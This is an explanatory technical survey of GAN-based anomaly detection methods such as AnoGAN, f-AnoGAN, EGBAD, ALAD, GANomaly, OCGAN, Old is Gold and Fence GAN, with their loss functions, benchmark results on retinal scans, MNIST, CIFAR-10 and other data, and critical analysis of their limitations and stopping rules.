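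The features' share of the score can differ from their weight of 0.1. In the example they contribute a quarter of the fluid patch's score, and in a real network their share depends on the number of pixels and features and on how large the values get. Schlegl and colleagues chose 0.1 after experiments with a set of face images rather than retinal images.

### The retinal study

The scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. Schlegl and colleagues trained on 270 scans of healthy eyes, each with 49 slices, chosen because they contained no pockets of fluid. Software located the upper and lower edges of the retina and flattened it, which removed differences in position and curvature unrelated to disease. They then cut one million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from random positions in the flattened scans and trained the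 GAN on them for 20 epochs.

The test set held 8,192 patches from 10 other healthy eyes and 10 eyes with fluid. Retina specialists had marked the fluid, and a patch counted as anomalous if it contained at least one marked pixel. The table compares AnoGAN with three alternatives. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of normal patches that the detector accepts.

| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
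|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Same GAN, with the discriminator's output in place of its features | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Discriminator's output on the input itself, without a search | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The search accounts for most of the improvement. With the same trained GAN, the discriminator alone reaches 0.72, and the search raises this to 0.89. The new feature loss detects anomalies better than the older discriminator loss when each is used alone, but in the weighted sum it adds only 0.01. Schlegl and colleagues attribute the small gain to the residual loss already working well on its own.

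The adversarial autoencoder replaces the generator with an encoder and a decoder, so it needs no search. It did badly because it reproduced the diseased patches too closely.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from only 20 people, and patches from one eye resemble each other, so the effective sample is much smaller than 8,192. The researchers also used the test labels to choose the threshold behind the sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, AnoGAN missed 27% of the patches with fluid and flagged 11% of the rest. Its precision was 0.88, which implies that about half the test patches contained fluid. If only one patch in a hundred contained fluid, about 6% of the flagged patches would contain it at the same error rates.

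Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections. AnoGAN also picked out hyperreflective foci, small bright spots that indicate disease but that nobody had marked in the test data. A patch with such spots and no fluid counted as normal, so flagging it lowered the measured specificity. Schlegl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects any test of a detector meant to find things missing from the labels.

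### Training an encoder after the GAN

The search is slow because each of the 500 steps runs the generator forwards and then computes gradients back through it. An encoder can learn to guess the code in a single pass instead. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, train a Wasserstein GAN on normal images first and then freeze it and train an encoder $E$ on the same kind of images. The encoder turns an image into a code, the generator turns the code back into an image, and training reduces the difference. *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, writes the encoder's loss as

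$$L_E = \frac{1}{n}\,\|x - G(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\,\|f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

averaged over the training images. Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ the number of discriminator features, and $\kappa$ a weight. Dividing by $n$ and $n_d$ turns AnoGAN's sums into averages, so the balance no longer depends on the size of the image. The anomaly score for a new image is the same expression, as in *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy using pathological images*, where $\kappa$ is 1.

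Like the autoencoder that did badly in the 2017 study, f-AnoGAN uses an encoder to feed a network that produces the copy. An autoencoder's encoder and decoder are trained together, so the decoder learns to copy whatever the encoder encodes. f-AnoGAN trains its generator before the encoder, which can then only select among images the generator can already produce.

Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that f-AnoGAN found fluid more accurately than AnoGAN on the same data and was fast enough for real-time use. They caution that f-AnoGAN was tested on small pieces of OCT scans, not the full-width scans that clinics use.

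Haloui and colleagues arrived at much the same design. They first tried searching with an extra penalty on codes that the random distribution would rarely produce. This separated more than half of the held-out zeros in MNIST from the other digits, but accurate results needed many steps per image. They then trained an encoder for the trained Wasserstein GAN, using only the squared pixel error as both the training loss and the anomaly score. They rescaled the encoder's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep the codes in the region the generator was trained on.

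### Training an encoder alongside the GAN

Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, train the encoder and the GAN together. Their detector is usually called EGBAD and builds on the bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN, whose discriminator receives an image and a code as a pair. The pair is either a real image with the encoder's code for it, $(x, E(x))$, or a random code with the generator's image of it, $(G(z), z)$. The discriminator tries to tell which kind it has, so it raises

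$$V(D,E,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z), z))]$$

while the encoder and generator lower it. They succeed completely only if both kinds of pair follow the same distribution, and in that case the encoder reverses the generator.

EGBAD uses AnoGAN's anomaly score but replaces the latent code found by search with the encoder's output, $E(x)$. The score gives a weight of 0.9 to $\|x - G(E(x))\|_1$, the sum of absolute pixel differences, and 0.1 to a discriminator term. On MNIST, with each digit held out in turn, EGBAD had a higher AUPRC than AnoGAN and took 8 milliseconds per batch of images instead of 6,657.

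Zenati and colleagues also ran tests on KDD99, a collection of network connection records. Attacks outnumber ordinary traffic in it, so the detector trains on attacks and has to flag ordinary traffic. They flagged the highest-scoring 20% of records and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. EGBAD scored 0.937, matching a non-GAN detector that combines an autoencoder with a mixture of Gaussians. The paper's F1 of 0.887 for AnoGAN can't be right, because the precision and recall it reports for AnoGAN average 0.854, and F1 never exceeds that average.

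Using the discriminator's features worked better than using its output on MNIST, but the output worked better on KDD99. Neither choice is reliably superior.

EGBAD's encoder is guaranteed to reverse the generator only at the theoretical optimum. *Combining GANs and AutoEncoders for Efficient Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that the training objective does not directly require the encoder and generator to be aligned. The encoder can therefore give an image a plausible code from which the generator produces a different image. A normal image then gets a high reconstruction error even though the generator may be able to produce it.

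Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, address this with a method known as ALAD. It trains one encoder, one generator and three discriminators:

- $D_{xz}$ does the same job as EGBAD's discriminator, with pairs of images and codes.
- $D_{xx}$ distinguishes an image paired with itself, $(x, x)$, from an image paired with its copy, $(x, G(E(x)))$. To fool it, the copy has to match the original.
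- $D_{zz}$ does the same for codes, with $(z, z)$ and $(z, E(G(z)))$.

For the score, ALAD takes the layer just before the output of $D_{xx}$ and measures how much its features change when the copy replaces the original:

$$A(x) = \|f_{xx}(x,x) - f_{xx}(x,G(E(x)))\|_1$$

Zenati and colleagues reasoned that the output of $D_{xx}$ itself would carry no information after perfect training, because copies and originals would then be indistinguishable. Their experiments support this. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten one-class problems per dataset.

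| Method and score | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ALAD, features of $D_{xx}$ | 0.575 | 0.607 |
| ALAD, sum of absolute pixel differences | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| ALAD, output of $D_{xx}$ | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| AnoGAN | 0.541 | 0.595 |

The learned features bring no gain over plain pixel differences on these images. All the values are also close to 0.5, partly because ALAD reproduces some anomalies well, a fault that OCGAN was designed to correct. On KDD99, ALAD's F1 was about the same with $D_{zz}$ and spectral normalisation (0.950), which were added to stabilise training, as without them (0.955). On SVHN, these additions raised the AUROC from 0.519 to 0.575. ALAD's clearest advantage over AnoGAN is speed. It takes 10.5 milliseconds per batch of SVHN images, while AnoGAN takes 10,496.

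### GANomaly: comparing two codes

Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, move the comparison from the image to the code. Their generator is itself an autoencoder. An encoder $G_E$ compresses the input to a code, a decoder draws a copy $G(x)$ from that code, and a second encoder $E$ compresses the copy. The score is the distance between the two codes:

$$A(x) = \|G_E(x) - E(G(x))\|_1$$

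Suppose an X-ray of a suitcase contains a gun. The first encoder may record the gun in its code, but the decoder was trained only on harmless luggage and leaves the gun out of the copy. The second encoder's code therefore lacks the gun and differs from the first.

All the networks train together on normal images. The generator and second encoder minimise a weighted sum of three losses: the difference between the discriminator's features for real and copied images (weight 1), the pixel difference between input and copy (weight 50), and the distance between the two codes (weight 1). Despite its large weight in training, the pixel difference is not used directly in the score.

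Akcay and colleagues tested GANomaly on X-ray images from security screening. The first three rows below use patches cut from baggage scans, and the last uses a UK government dataset of concealed firearms and harmless parcels and bags. The values are AUROC.

| Anomaly | AnoGAN | EGBAD | GANomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| Gun parts | 0.511 | 0.591 | 0.662 |
| Knife | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.520 |
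| Concealed firearm | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.882 |

GANomaly does clearly better on guns, but on knives it performs close to chance and ranks last of the three. Akcay and colleagues attribute this to the simple shape of a knife. Bags contain many harmless long, thin objects, so the decoder may already be able to produce something much like a blade.

A result on MNIST supports comparing codes. When the digit 2 was held out of training, the decoder could still produce recognisable 2s, so the copies were little help in detecting them. The distance between the codes still separated the 2s from the other digits. GANomaly was also the fastest of the three methods, taking 2.8 milliseconds on MNIST, compared with 8.9 for EGBAD and 7,120 for AnoGAN.

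### Why some digits are harder than others

Haloui and colleagues published their encoder's AUPRC for each held-out digit in MNIST, and the values vary widely. They compared these with EGBAD's values, which they read off a graph, and with those of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained without a discriminator.

| Held-out digit | Wasserstein GAN with encoder | EGBAD | VAE |
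|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

All three methods score lowest on 1, 7 and 9, so the cause probably lies in the digits and the use of pixel errors rather than in any one network. A 1 is a single stroke, and if it covers 50 pixels while a 0 covers 150, a blank image has a third as much squared error when compared with the 1 as with the 0. An untidy but normal 8 can easily have a larger error than a badly copied 1. The 7 and 9 also closely resemble some of the remaining digits.

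When Haloui and colleagues held out the digit 4, the network tended to redraw 4s as 9s. A reconstruction detector should replace an unfamiliar image with a familiar one in this way, and the AUPRC of 0.83 reflects the pixels that changed.

EGBAD scored 0.30 for the digit 1, below the chance level of about 0.36, so it evidently rated many 1s as more normal than the digits it had trained on.

The VAE column can't be compared with the rest of the table. On a test set with 36% anomalies, the lowest possible AUPRC is about 0.21. A detector that ranked every anomaly below every normal image would get this score, because precision still climbs to 0.36 by the end of the list. Three of the VAE's values are below 0.21. Haloui and colleagues copied them from an earlier paper, which must have used a different mix of images or a different measure.

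The method did less well on data other than images. On movement data from smartphones, it reached an AUPRC of 0.70 when lying down was the anomaly. With a different network and walking downstairs as the anomaly, the reconstruction errors of normal and anomalous samples overlapped too much to separate them.

### False alarms from a failed search and from mode collapse

A normal image can have a high reconstruction error if the generator can produce it but the search fails to find the right code. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can stop at a code that is better than its neighbours but much worse than the best one.

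A toy generator shows how this happens. Its images have two pixels, and its code is a single number $z$ between −2 and 2. As $z$ rises from −2 to 0, the image changes steadily from (1, 0) to (0, 1). As $z$ rises further to 2, the image fades to (0, 0). Now take the normal input (1, 0), using the residual loss alone:

| Code $z$ | Generated image | Residual loss for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
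| −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1 |

A search that starts at −1 moves left and finds the perfect copy. One that starts at 1 moves right, because the loss falls in that direction, and ends at the blank image with a loss of 1. An anomaly such as (1, 0.6) scores only 0.6 if its search starts at −1. The detector can therefore rate the anomaly as more normal than the normal input because of where the searches randomly start.

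Searching from several starting codes and keeping the lowest loss makes this less likely. In the toy example, half the starting codes fail, so five independent searches would all fail only once in 32 times, but they would take five times as long. An encoder removes the randomness by making one guess at the code, but if that guess is poor for a normal image that differs somewhat from the training set, the image still gets a high score.

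Mode collapse causes false alarms that no search can prevent. If the toy generator could produce only the images from (0, 1) to (0, 0), the normal input (1, 0) would score at least 1 wherever the search started. Haloui and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN to avoid mode collapse.

A developer can check whether the search or the generator is at fault by repeating the search from different starting points on normal images held out of training. If an image's score drops, the first search failed. If the score stays high from every starting point, the generator probably can't produce the image.

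Haloui and colleagues attribute their detector's advantage over EGBAD to the Wasserstein GAN's better coverage of the data. This is plausible, but they also trained the encoder separately and used a different score, and they did not test these changes one at a time. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test, because it changed the loss for f-AnoGAN's generator and discriminator but kept the encoder's loss the same. Detection improved greatly on Hyper-Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, but only slightly on LAG, a set of eye photographs. The quality of the GAN can therefore limit the detector's performance, though how much depends on the data.

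### Reconstruction scores in medical imaging since 2019

AnoGAN and these successors date from 2017 to 2019, and newer methods have overtaken them on retinal scans. In *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on 48,286 normal OCT slices and tested them on 2,019 slices, about half of which showed one of three conditions. f-AnoGAN had the highest AUROC of the older methods in the comparison, 0.763, but the researchers' own best model reached 0.921. The 0.763 is not directly comparable with the 0.89 from the 2017 study, which used small patches and counted only fluid as an anomaly.

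Haghighi and colleagues' model still scores images by reconstruction error. They started with a large network already trained on everyday photographs and added a simple layer to reconstruct the scan from its features. With the large network frozen, the AUROC was 0.577. Training it to reconstruct normal retinas raised this only to 0.625. The largest gain, to 0.910, came from also training it to give normal scans with artificial damage different features from undamaged ones. Concentrating the loss on the retina raised the AUROC to its final value of 0.921.

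They attribute the poor start to the ability of large pretrained networks to represent almost any image, including a diseased retina. The reconstruction then contains the lesion, so subtracting the reconstruction from the input leaves nothing to detect. A GAN trained only on healthy scans can represent a narrower range of images, which reduces this problem but makes its reconstructions of healthy tissue less accurate.

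Inexact copies matter most when the lesion is faint. If the copy of a 64 by 64 pixel patch is off by 0.02 per pixel on average, that error alone adds about 82 to the residual loss. A pocket of fluid covering 400 pixels, each 0.8 darker than in the copy, adds about 320 and stands out. A faint lesion covering 100 pixels that differ by 0.1 adds only about 10, which normal variation in the quality of the copies could easily hide.

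The medical literature describes the same pattern. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) suggests that reconstruction error may work well for detecting large bleeds in brain scans but poorly for ischemia (reduced blood supply), which changes the brightness only slightly. Wittmann and colleagues, who include three of AnoGAN's five authors, reviewed studies of the retina and found that several kinds of anomaly detectors worked best on features with sharp edges and strong contrast, such as fluid. They expect subtle changes, such as a slight dimming of one retinal layer, to be harder to detect.

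*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) notes that imperfect reconstructions cause many false positives, but that autoencoders get worse at detecting anomalies as their reconstructions improve, because they start to reproduce the anomalies too. *CFR-Net* (2026) still describes a tension between reconstructing images faithfully and keeping anomalies visible, especially where faint lesions are interwoven with healthy tissue.

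## OCGAN: stopping the generator from reproducing anomalies

A reconstruction-based detector trained only on normal data can still copy anomalies well. In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained a denoising autoencoder (one that learns to remove added noise from images) only on handwritten 8s. It also made good copies of 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s, so the reconstruction errors for these digits were low.

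To see why an autoencoder trained only on 8s can also reproduce a 1, Perera and colleagues took the codes of two 8s and decoded points on a path between them. Some of the resulting images looked like a 1. Training had determined the decoder's output for the codes of the training 8s, but not for the codes in between, where the encoder can place a 1. This is more likely when the normal class has a complicated shape. In their comparison, a denoising autoencoder has an AUROC of 0.999 with 1 as the normal class but only 0.740 with 8.

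### How far the copying can go

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reproduce points at any distance from its training data. Suppose all normal points lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An autoencoder can compress each point to the average of its coordinates and use that average for both when decoding. It then reproduces both (0.3, 0.3) and the distant outlier (100, 100) without error. But it reconstructs (0.6, 0.4), which is very close to the normal data, as (0.5, 0.5), so that point gets a higher anomaly score than the outlier.

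Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. They trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched that space for images the autoencoder could reproduce. One of these images shared some features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

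Simple images can be easier to copy than normal ones. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* tested a variational autoencoder trained on sharp photographs and found that it copied strongly blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones. Its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133, so it usually ranked the sharp photograph as more anomalous than the blurred one.

None of these networks was trained adversarially, but training a GAN's generator on normal data does not by itself determine its output for unfamiliar codes either.

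### Making every code produce a normal image

Perera and colleagues reasoned that if every code produces an 8, a 1 must come back as an 8 and will have a large reconstruction error. OCGAN (short for one-class GAN) starts from a denoising autoencoder and adds four constraints:

1. The last layer of the encoder applies the tanh function, which squeezes every number in the code into the range from −1 to 1. All codes now lie inside a cube with as many dimensions as the code has numbers, and training can sample from the whole cube.
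2. A latent discriminator $D_l$ compares the codes of normal images with points drawn evenly from the cube. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which spreads the codes of normal images across the cube. If they crowded into one corner, the reconstruction loss would shape the generator's output only there.
3. An image discriminator $D_v$ compares normal images with images generated from random points in the cube. The generator learns to make these look normal too.
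4. A gradient search looks for codes that still produce bad images, and the generator trains on them.

With $E$ for the encoder, $G$ for the generator, $n$ for the added noise and $s$ for a random point in the cube, the first three constraints give these terms:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \|x - G(E(x+n))\|^2$$

$$V_{\text{latent}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log D_l(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_l(E(x+n)))]$$

$$V_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_v(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log(1 - D_v(G(s)))]$$

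The discriminators raise $V_{\text{latent}}$ and $V_{\text{image}}$. The encoder and generator lower both, along with $L_{\text{rec}}$. Perera and colleagues gave $L_{\text{rec}}$ a weight of 10 because they wanted accurate copies of normal images.

The fourth constraint is necessary because random sampling misses parts of the cube. Even a cube with 100 dimensions has more than $10^{30}$ corners, so training can cover only a tiny part of it. When Perera and colleagues trained on 9s without the search, most random codes gave a 9, but one gave something closer to a 0. A shorter code would be easier to cover but would preserve less detail, making the copies of normal images worse.

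The search uses another network, a classifier that learns to tell copies of normal images from images generated from random codes. In each round of training, OCGAN draws a batch of random codes and moves them five small gradient steps that make the classifier more confident that the generated images are not normal. Unlike AnoGAN's search for the best copy of an input, this search looks for the generator's worst output. In one case, it turned a 2 into something like a 7. The generator then learns to produce normal images from the codes found. Some searches barely change the image, which does no harm. The discriminators continue to train on random codes, because the poor images found by the search would make their task too easy.

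At test time, OCGAN needs only the encoder and the generator, and the anomaly score is the reconstruction error.

### Results under two protocols

Perera and colleagues used two versions of the one-class protocol. In the first, they trained on 80% of the images of one class and tested on the other 20% plus an equal number of anomalies. In the second, they used each dataset's own training and test split and tested on all classes. COIL100 contains photographs of 100 objects from different angles. The values are mean AUROC.

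| Dataset | Protocol | OCGAN | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL100 | first | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| Fashion-MNIST | first | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| MNIST | first | 0.977 | 0.932 |
| MNIST | second | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | second | 0.657 | 0.648 |

On the digit 8, OCGAN scored 0.939, compared with 0.740 for the denoising autoencoder. But a variational autoencoder, which has no discriminator, scored 0.923 on the same digit and averaged 0.970 on MNIST. OCGAN was first or joint first on eight of the ten digits (Perera and colleagues write nine, but their table shows eight).

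CIFAR-10 is much harder. OCGAN's AUROC ranged from 0.531 with cars as the normal class to 0.820 with ships, and it came first on only two of the ten classes. It had the highest average, but its lead over Deep SVDD, which embeds normal data in a hypersphere, was only 0.009. Perera and colleagues used the same preprocessing as Deep SVDD but also subtracted the average image of the normal class, and this step alone could account for the lead. They attribute the low scores to the varied backgrounds and positions of the objects, and say OCGAN works best on images of a single, well-aligned object.

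They measured the contribution of each part on MNIST by adding them one at a time:

| Parts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.957 |
| With latent discriminator | 0.959 |
| With both discriminators | 0.971 |
| With both discriminators and the search for bad codes | 0.975 |

The image discriminator provides two thirds of the 0.018 gain. The test may undervalue the latent discriminator, whose main purpose is to spread the normal codes over the region from which the image discriminator's samples come. Together, the adversarial parts reduce the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4.3% to 2.5%. But the autoencoder alone scores 0.957, while the denoising autoencoder in the main comparison averages 0.877. Perera and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is more than four times the gain from all the adversarial parts.

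The constraints are also imperfect. *Novelty Detection via Non-Adversarial Generative Network* (2020), which proposes a rival method, found that an OCGAN trained on 8s still reconstructed a 1 as something resembling a 1.

The newer paper *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* trains an autoencoder on normal images with added distortion. The loss pushes the output towards the clean image and away from the distorted one, so copying the input increases the loss. A second autoencoder does the same with the codes of the first. This raised the average on CIFAR-10 from OCGAN's 0.656 to 0.717, which is still weak.

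### Why accuracy swings during training

A detector can also score the generator's copy of an image with the discriminator instead of measuring the reconstruction error. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018) trains a denoising autoencoder as the generator and a discriminator to distinguish original normal images from the generator's copies. The detector flags a new image $x$ if $D(G(x))$ is low. The generator is meant to clean up normal images and distort anomalies, which makes the two easier to separate.

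Sabokrou and colleagues tested this on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, with one, three or five categories as normal and miscellaneous images as anomalies. Passing each image through the generator before scoring it raised the AUROC by about 0.01 in all three cases, such as from 0.932 to 0.942 with one category. They warned that it is critical when training stops, because the networks are undertrained if it stops too early and the generator's output deteriorates if it continues too long. They stopped once the reconstruction error on normal images fell below a small threshold, a criterion they called subjective.

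*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) measured the detector's AUROC during training on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos of a walkway. The training videos show only pedestrians, and the anomalies include bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. The AUROC swung widely even between consecutive epochs, so stopping training one epoch later could produce a much worse detector, and the training loss would not reveal it.

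The discriminator's task explains much of this. It learns to separate normal originals from copies of normal images, but at test time it receives only copies. *Stabilizing Adversarially Learned One-Class Novelty Detection Using Pseudo Anomalies*, a 2022 extension by Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, shows that on MNIST, before any correction, the discriminator rated the copies of both normal digits and anomalies as fake. Because it never learns to separate normal images from anomalies, any remaining difference between its ratings of the two groups is a by-product of adversarial training, and each update can change it.

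### Retraining the discriminator with an older generator

Old is Gold gives the discriminator a different task, which is to tell good copies from bad ones. The first phase trains both networks as Sabokrou and colleagues did, but saves a copy of the generator after the first epoch, when its reconstructions are still poor. The second phase freezes the current generator $G$ and the older copy $G_{\text{old}}$ and trains only the discriminator, for 75 steps. It learns to output 0 for good examples and 1 for bad ones:

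- The good examples are normal images $x$ and their current copies $G(x)$.
- The bad examples are the older generator's copies, $G_{\text{old}}(x)$, and "pseudo-anomalies". To make a pseudo-anomaly, the method averages the older generator's copies of two different normal images, pixel by pixel, and passes the result through the current generator.

In symbols, the averaged image is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{G_{\text{old}}(x_i) + G_{\text{old}}(x_j)}{2}$$

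and the discriminator maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x))] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(x)))] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G_{\text{old}}(x))] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(\bar{x}))]$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The anomaly score of a new image is $D(G(x))$, where higher now means more anomalous. ALGAN later used earlier generated images for a similar purpose.

The generator is fixed in the second phase, so training is no longer adversarial. On Ped2, the AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.981 and varied much less with the epoch at which the first phase ended. Additional steps in the second phase did not reduce it. On Caltech-256, the method scored 0.982, 0.977 and 0.981 with one, three and five normal categories, while the original classifier's score fell from 0.942 to 0.923 as the number of categories increased. The generator often reproduced anomalies quite well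 in these tests, but the discriminator still detected them from small distortions. Old is Gold therefore also addresses the problem behind OCGAN, because it can detect an anomaly even when the generator's copy is good overall.

Zaheer and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which of them matter on Ped2:

| Training of the discriminator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.929 |
| Second phase without pseudo-anomalies | 0.951 |
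| Second phase without the older generator's copies | 0.959 |
| Averaged images not passed through the current generator | 0.885 |
| Complete second phase | 0.981 |

The result of 0.885 is worse than the result without a second phase. Zaheer and colleagues explain that every test image passes through the current generator, so the discriminator has to learn what that generator does to unusual input. It is harder to understand why removing the older generator's copies lowers the result by 0.022, since they have a weight of only 0.001 in the objective.

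### A stopping rule based on reconstruction loss

The 2022 extension decides automatically when to end the first phase. After a short initial period, usually one epoch, it compares the reconstruction losses $L_R$ of the older and newer generators on normal data. Training of the generator ends when

$$\frac{L_R(G_{\text{old}})}{L_R(G_{\text{new}})} > 1.25$$

For example, if the older generator has a loss of 0.050, the first phase ends as soon as a newer one's loss falls below 0.040. Under the same rule, a later version replaces the older generator if it is worse, since the older one only has to supply bad copies.

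The extension also makes pseudo-anomalies differently, averaging the codes of two normal images instead of their pixels and decoding the result with the older generator. To test stability, Zaheer and colleagues ran the second phase after each of about 500 training steps on MNIST. The average AUROC over these stopping points was 0.805 for the original classifier and 0.977 for the new method. With pixel averaging, the new method still reached 0.962, so most of the stability comes from retraining the discriminator.

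The difference between the two versions of the method is smaller over repeated runs. Over ten runs on MNIST, Old is Gold averaged 0.964, with a low of 0.931. Adding the stopping rule raised the average to 0.971, and the full extension raised it to 0.979, with a low of 0.955. On Ped2, the extension scored 0.983, only 0.002 more than Old is Gold.

Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, address unstable training by averaging instead. They train three generators and three discriminators in random pairings and average the anomaly scores of all nine pairs, which takes about three times as long as training one GAN. Averaging can smooth out one network's errors, but it doesn't show when to stop training. With each MNIST digit held out in turn, the ensemble raised GANomaly's mean AUROC from 0.768 to 0.830. (Han and colleagues print 0.673 for the single GANomaly, but their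 ten values average 0.768.) Results were uneven on CIFAR-10, where ensembling a GANomaly variant raised its AUROC from 0.448 to 0.998 with birds as the anomaly but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.764 with frogs.

### Can a developer choose the stopping point without anomalies?

Perera and colleagues kept the version of OCGAN with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out normal images. A developer can apply this stopping rule without labelled anomalies, though without them it is much harder to know whether the rule has picked a good detector. The rule excludes versions that copy normal data badly, but it could still select one that also copies anomalies well, so it depends on OCGAN's other constraints having worked.

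Old is Gold originally used labels indirectly. Zaheer and colleagues ran the first phase for 20 to 30 epochs because the original classifier's AUROC peaked in that range, and calculating AUROC requires known anomalies. The 2022 rule needs only normal data once its threshold is set. They used a threshold of 1.25 on all six datasets, including medical and network data, which suggests it may transfer to new problems. But they had compared thresholds by AUROC on three of those datasets, and chose 1.25 partly because training could reach it on all six.

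Most research on stopping without labels has considered a different situation, in which the training set already contains outliers. *EntropyStop* (2024), which is designed for this case, monitors the entropy of the training losses. *GradStop* (2024) criticises this signal because it doesn't take into account how training relates to the goal of detection, and notes that label-free methods are still scarce. Even *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (September 2026) chose among saved versions of its networks using a validation set that included anomalies, as Murase and Fukumizu did for ALGAN. Its AUROC of 0.717 on CIFAR-10 may therefore also be overstated.

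Bouman and Heskes doubt that anyone can accurately predict from normal data alone whether an autoencoder will fail. In some of their experiments, regions of wrongly low reconstruction error disappeared in one epoch and came back in the next. They recommend at least searching the latent space for strange images that the network reproduces well, using gradient descent if the space is too large for a grid. The search needs no labelled anomalies, but a person has to inspect the results. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, one suspicious region contained a mixture of the two digits, which was a real failure. Another contained only slanted 1s, which the detector was right to accept.

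## Fence GAN: generating samples at the edge of the data

Old is Gold improved the discriminator after GAN training had ended, by training it to reject bad copies. Fence GAN changes the GAN training itself and trains the generator to produce samples at the edge of the normal data. A discriminator that learns to reject these samples should also learn where the normal data end.

### Why a perfect generator does not help

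If an ordinary generator matches the data exactly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every normal input, and nothing constrains its output elsewhere. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, found a similar problem in classifiers trained with few labels. Their discriminator is also the classifier, and it sorts inputs into $K$ real classes plus an extra class for generated samples. Assigning an unlabelled real example to any of the real classes counts as correct.

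With a perfect generator, real and generated samples are equally common everywhere, so the optimal network gives the extra class a probability of 1/2 for every input. It can still divide the other half among the real classes as inaccurately as before. For example, a network can keep confusing 4s with 9s beyond its few labelled examples and still be optimal, so a perfect generator doesn't ensure better classification.

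Dai and colleagues therefore want a "complement" generator, whose samples fill the gaps between classes. Their proof concerns the features $f$ that the network computes just before its output. The score for class $k$ is $w_k^\top f$, and the extra class always scores 0. Suppose the network mistakes a 4 for a 9:

1. The score for "9" is positive at this 4, and also at any labelled 9.
2. The score is linear in $f$, so it is positive everywhere on the straight line between the two.
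3. That line crosses the gap between the classes, where the generated samples have forced every real class's score down to 0 or below.

This is a contradiction, so the network can't make the mistake. The proof requires samples throughout the gap. If every point in the gap is within $\varepsilon$ of a generated sample, and no $w_k$ is longer than $C$, the scores there stay below $C\varepsilon$. Where samples are missing, the output depends on how smoothly the network extrapolates.

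In the experiments, spreading the samples out helped more than moving them away from the data. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, a term that makes the generated features more diverse cut the error rate from 6.83% to 4.63%. Penalising samples in dense regions barely changed the SVHN result. On MNIST with 100 labels, it reduced errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the standard deviations were about 10.

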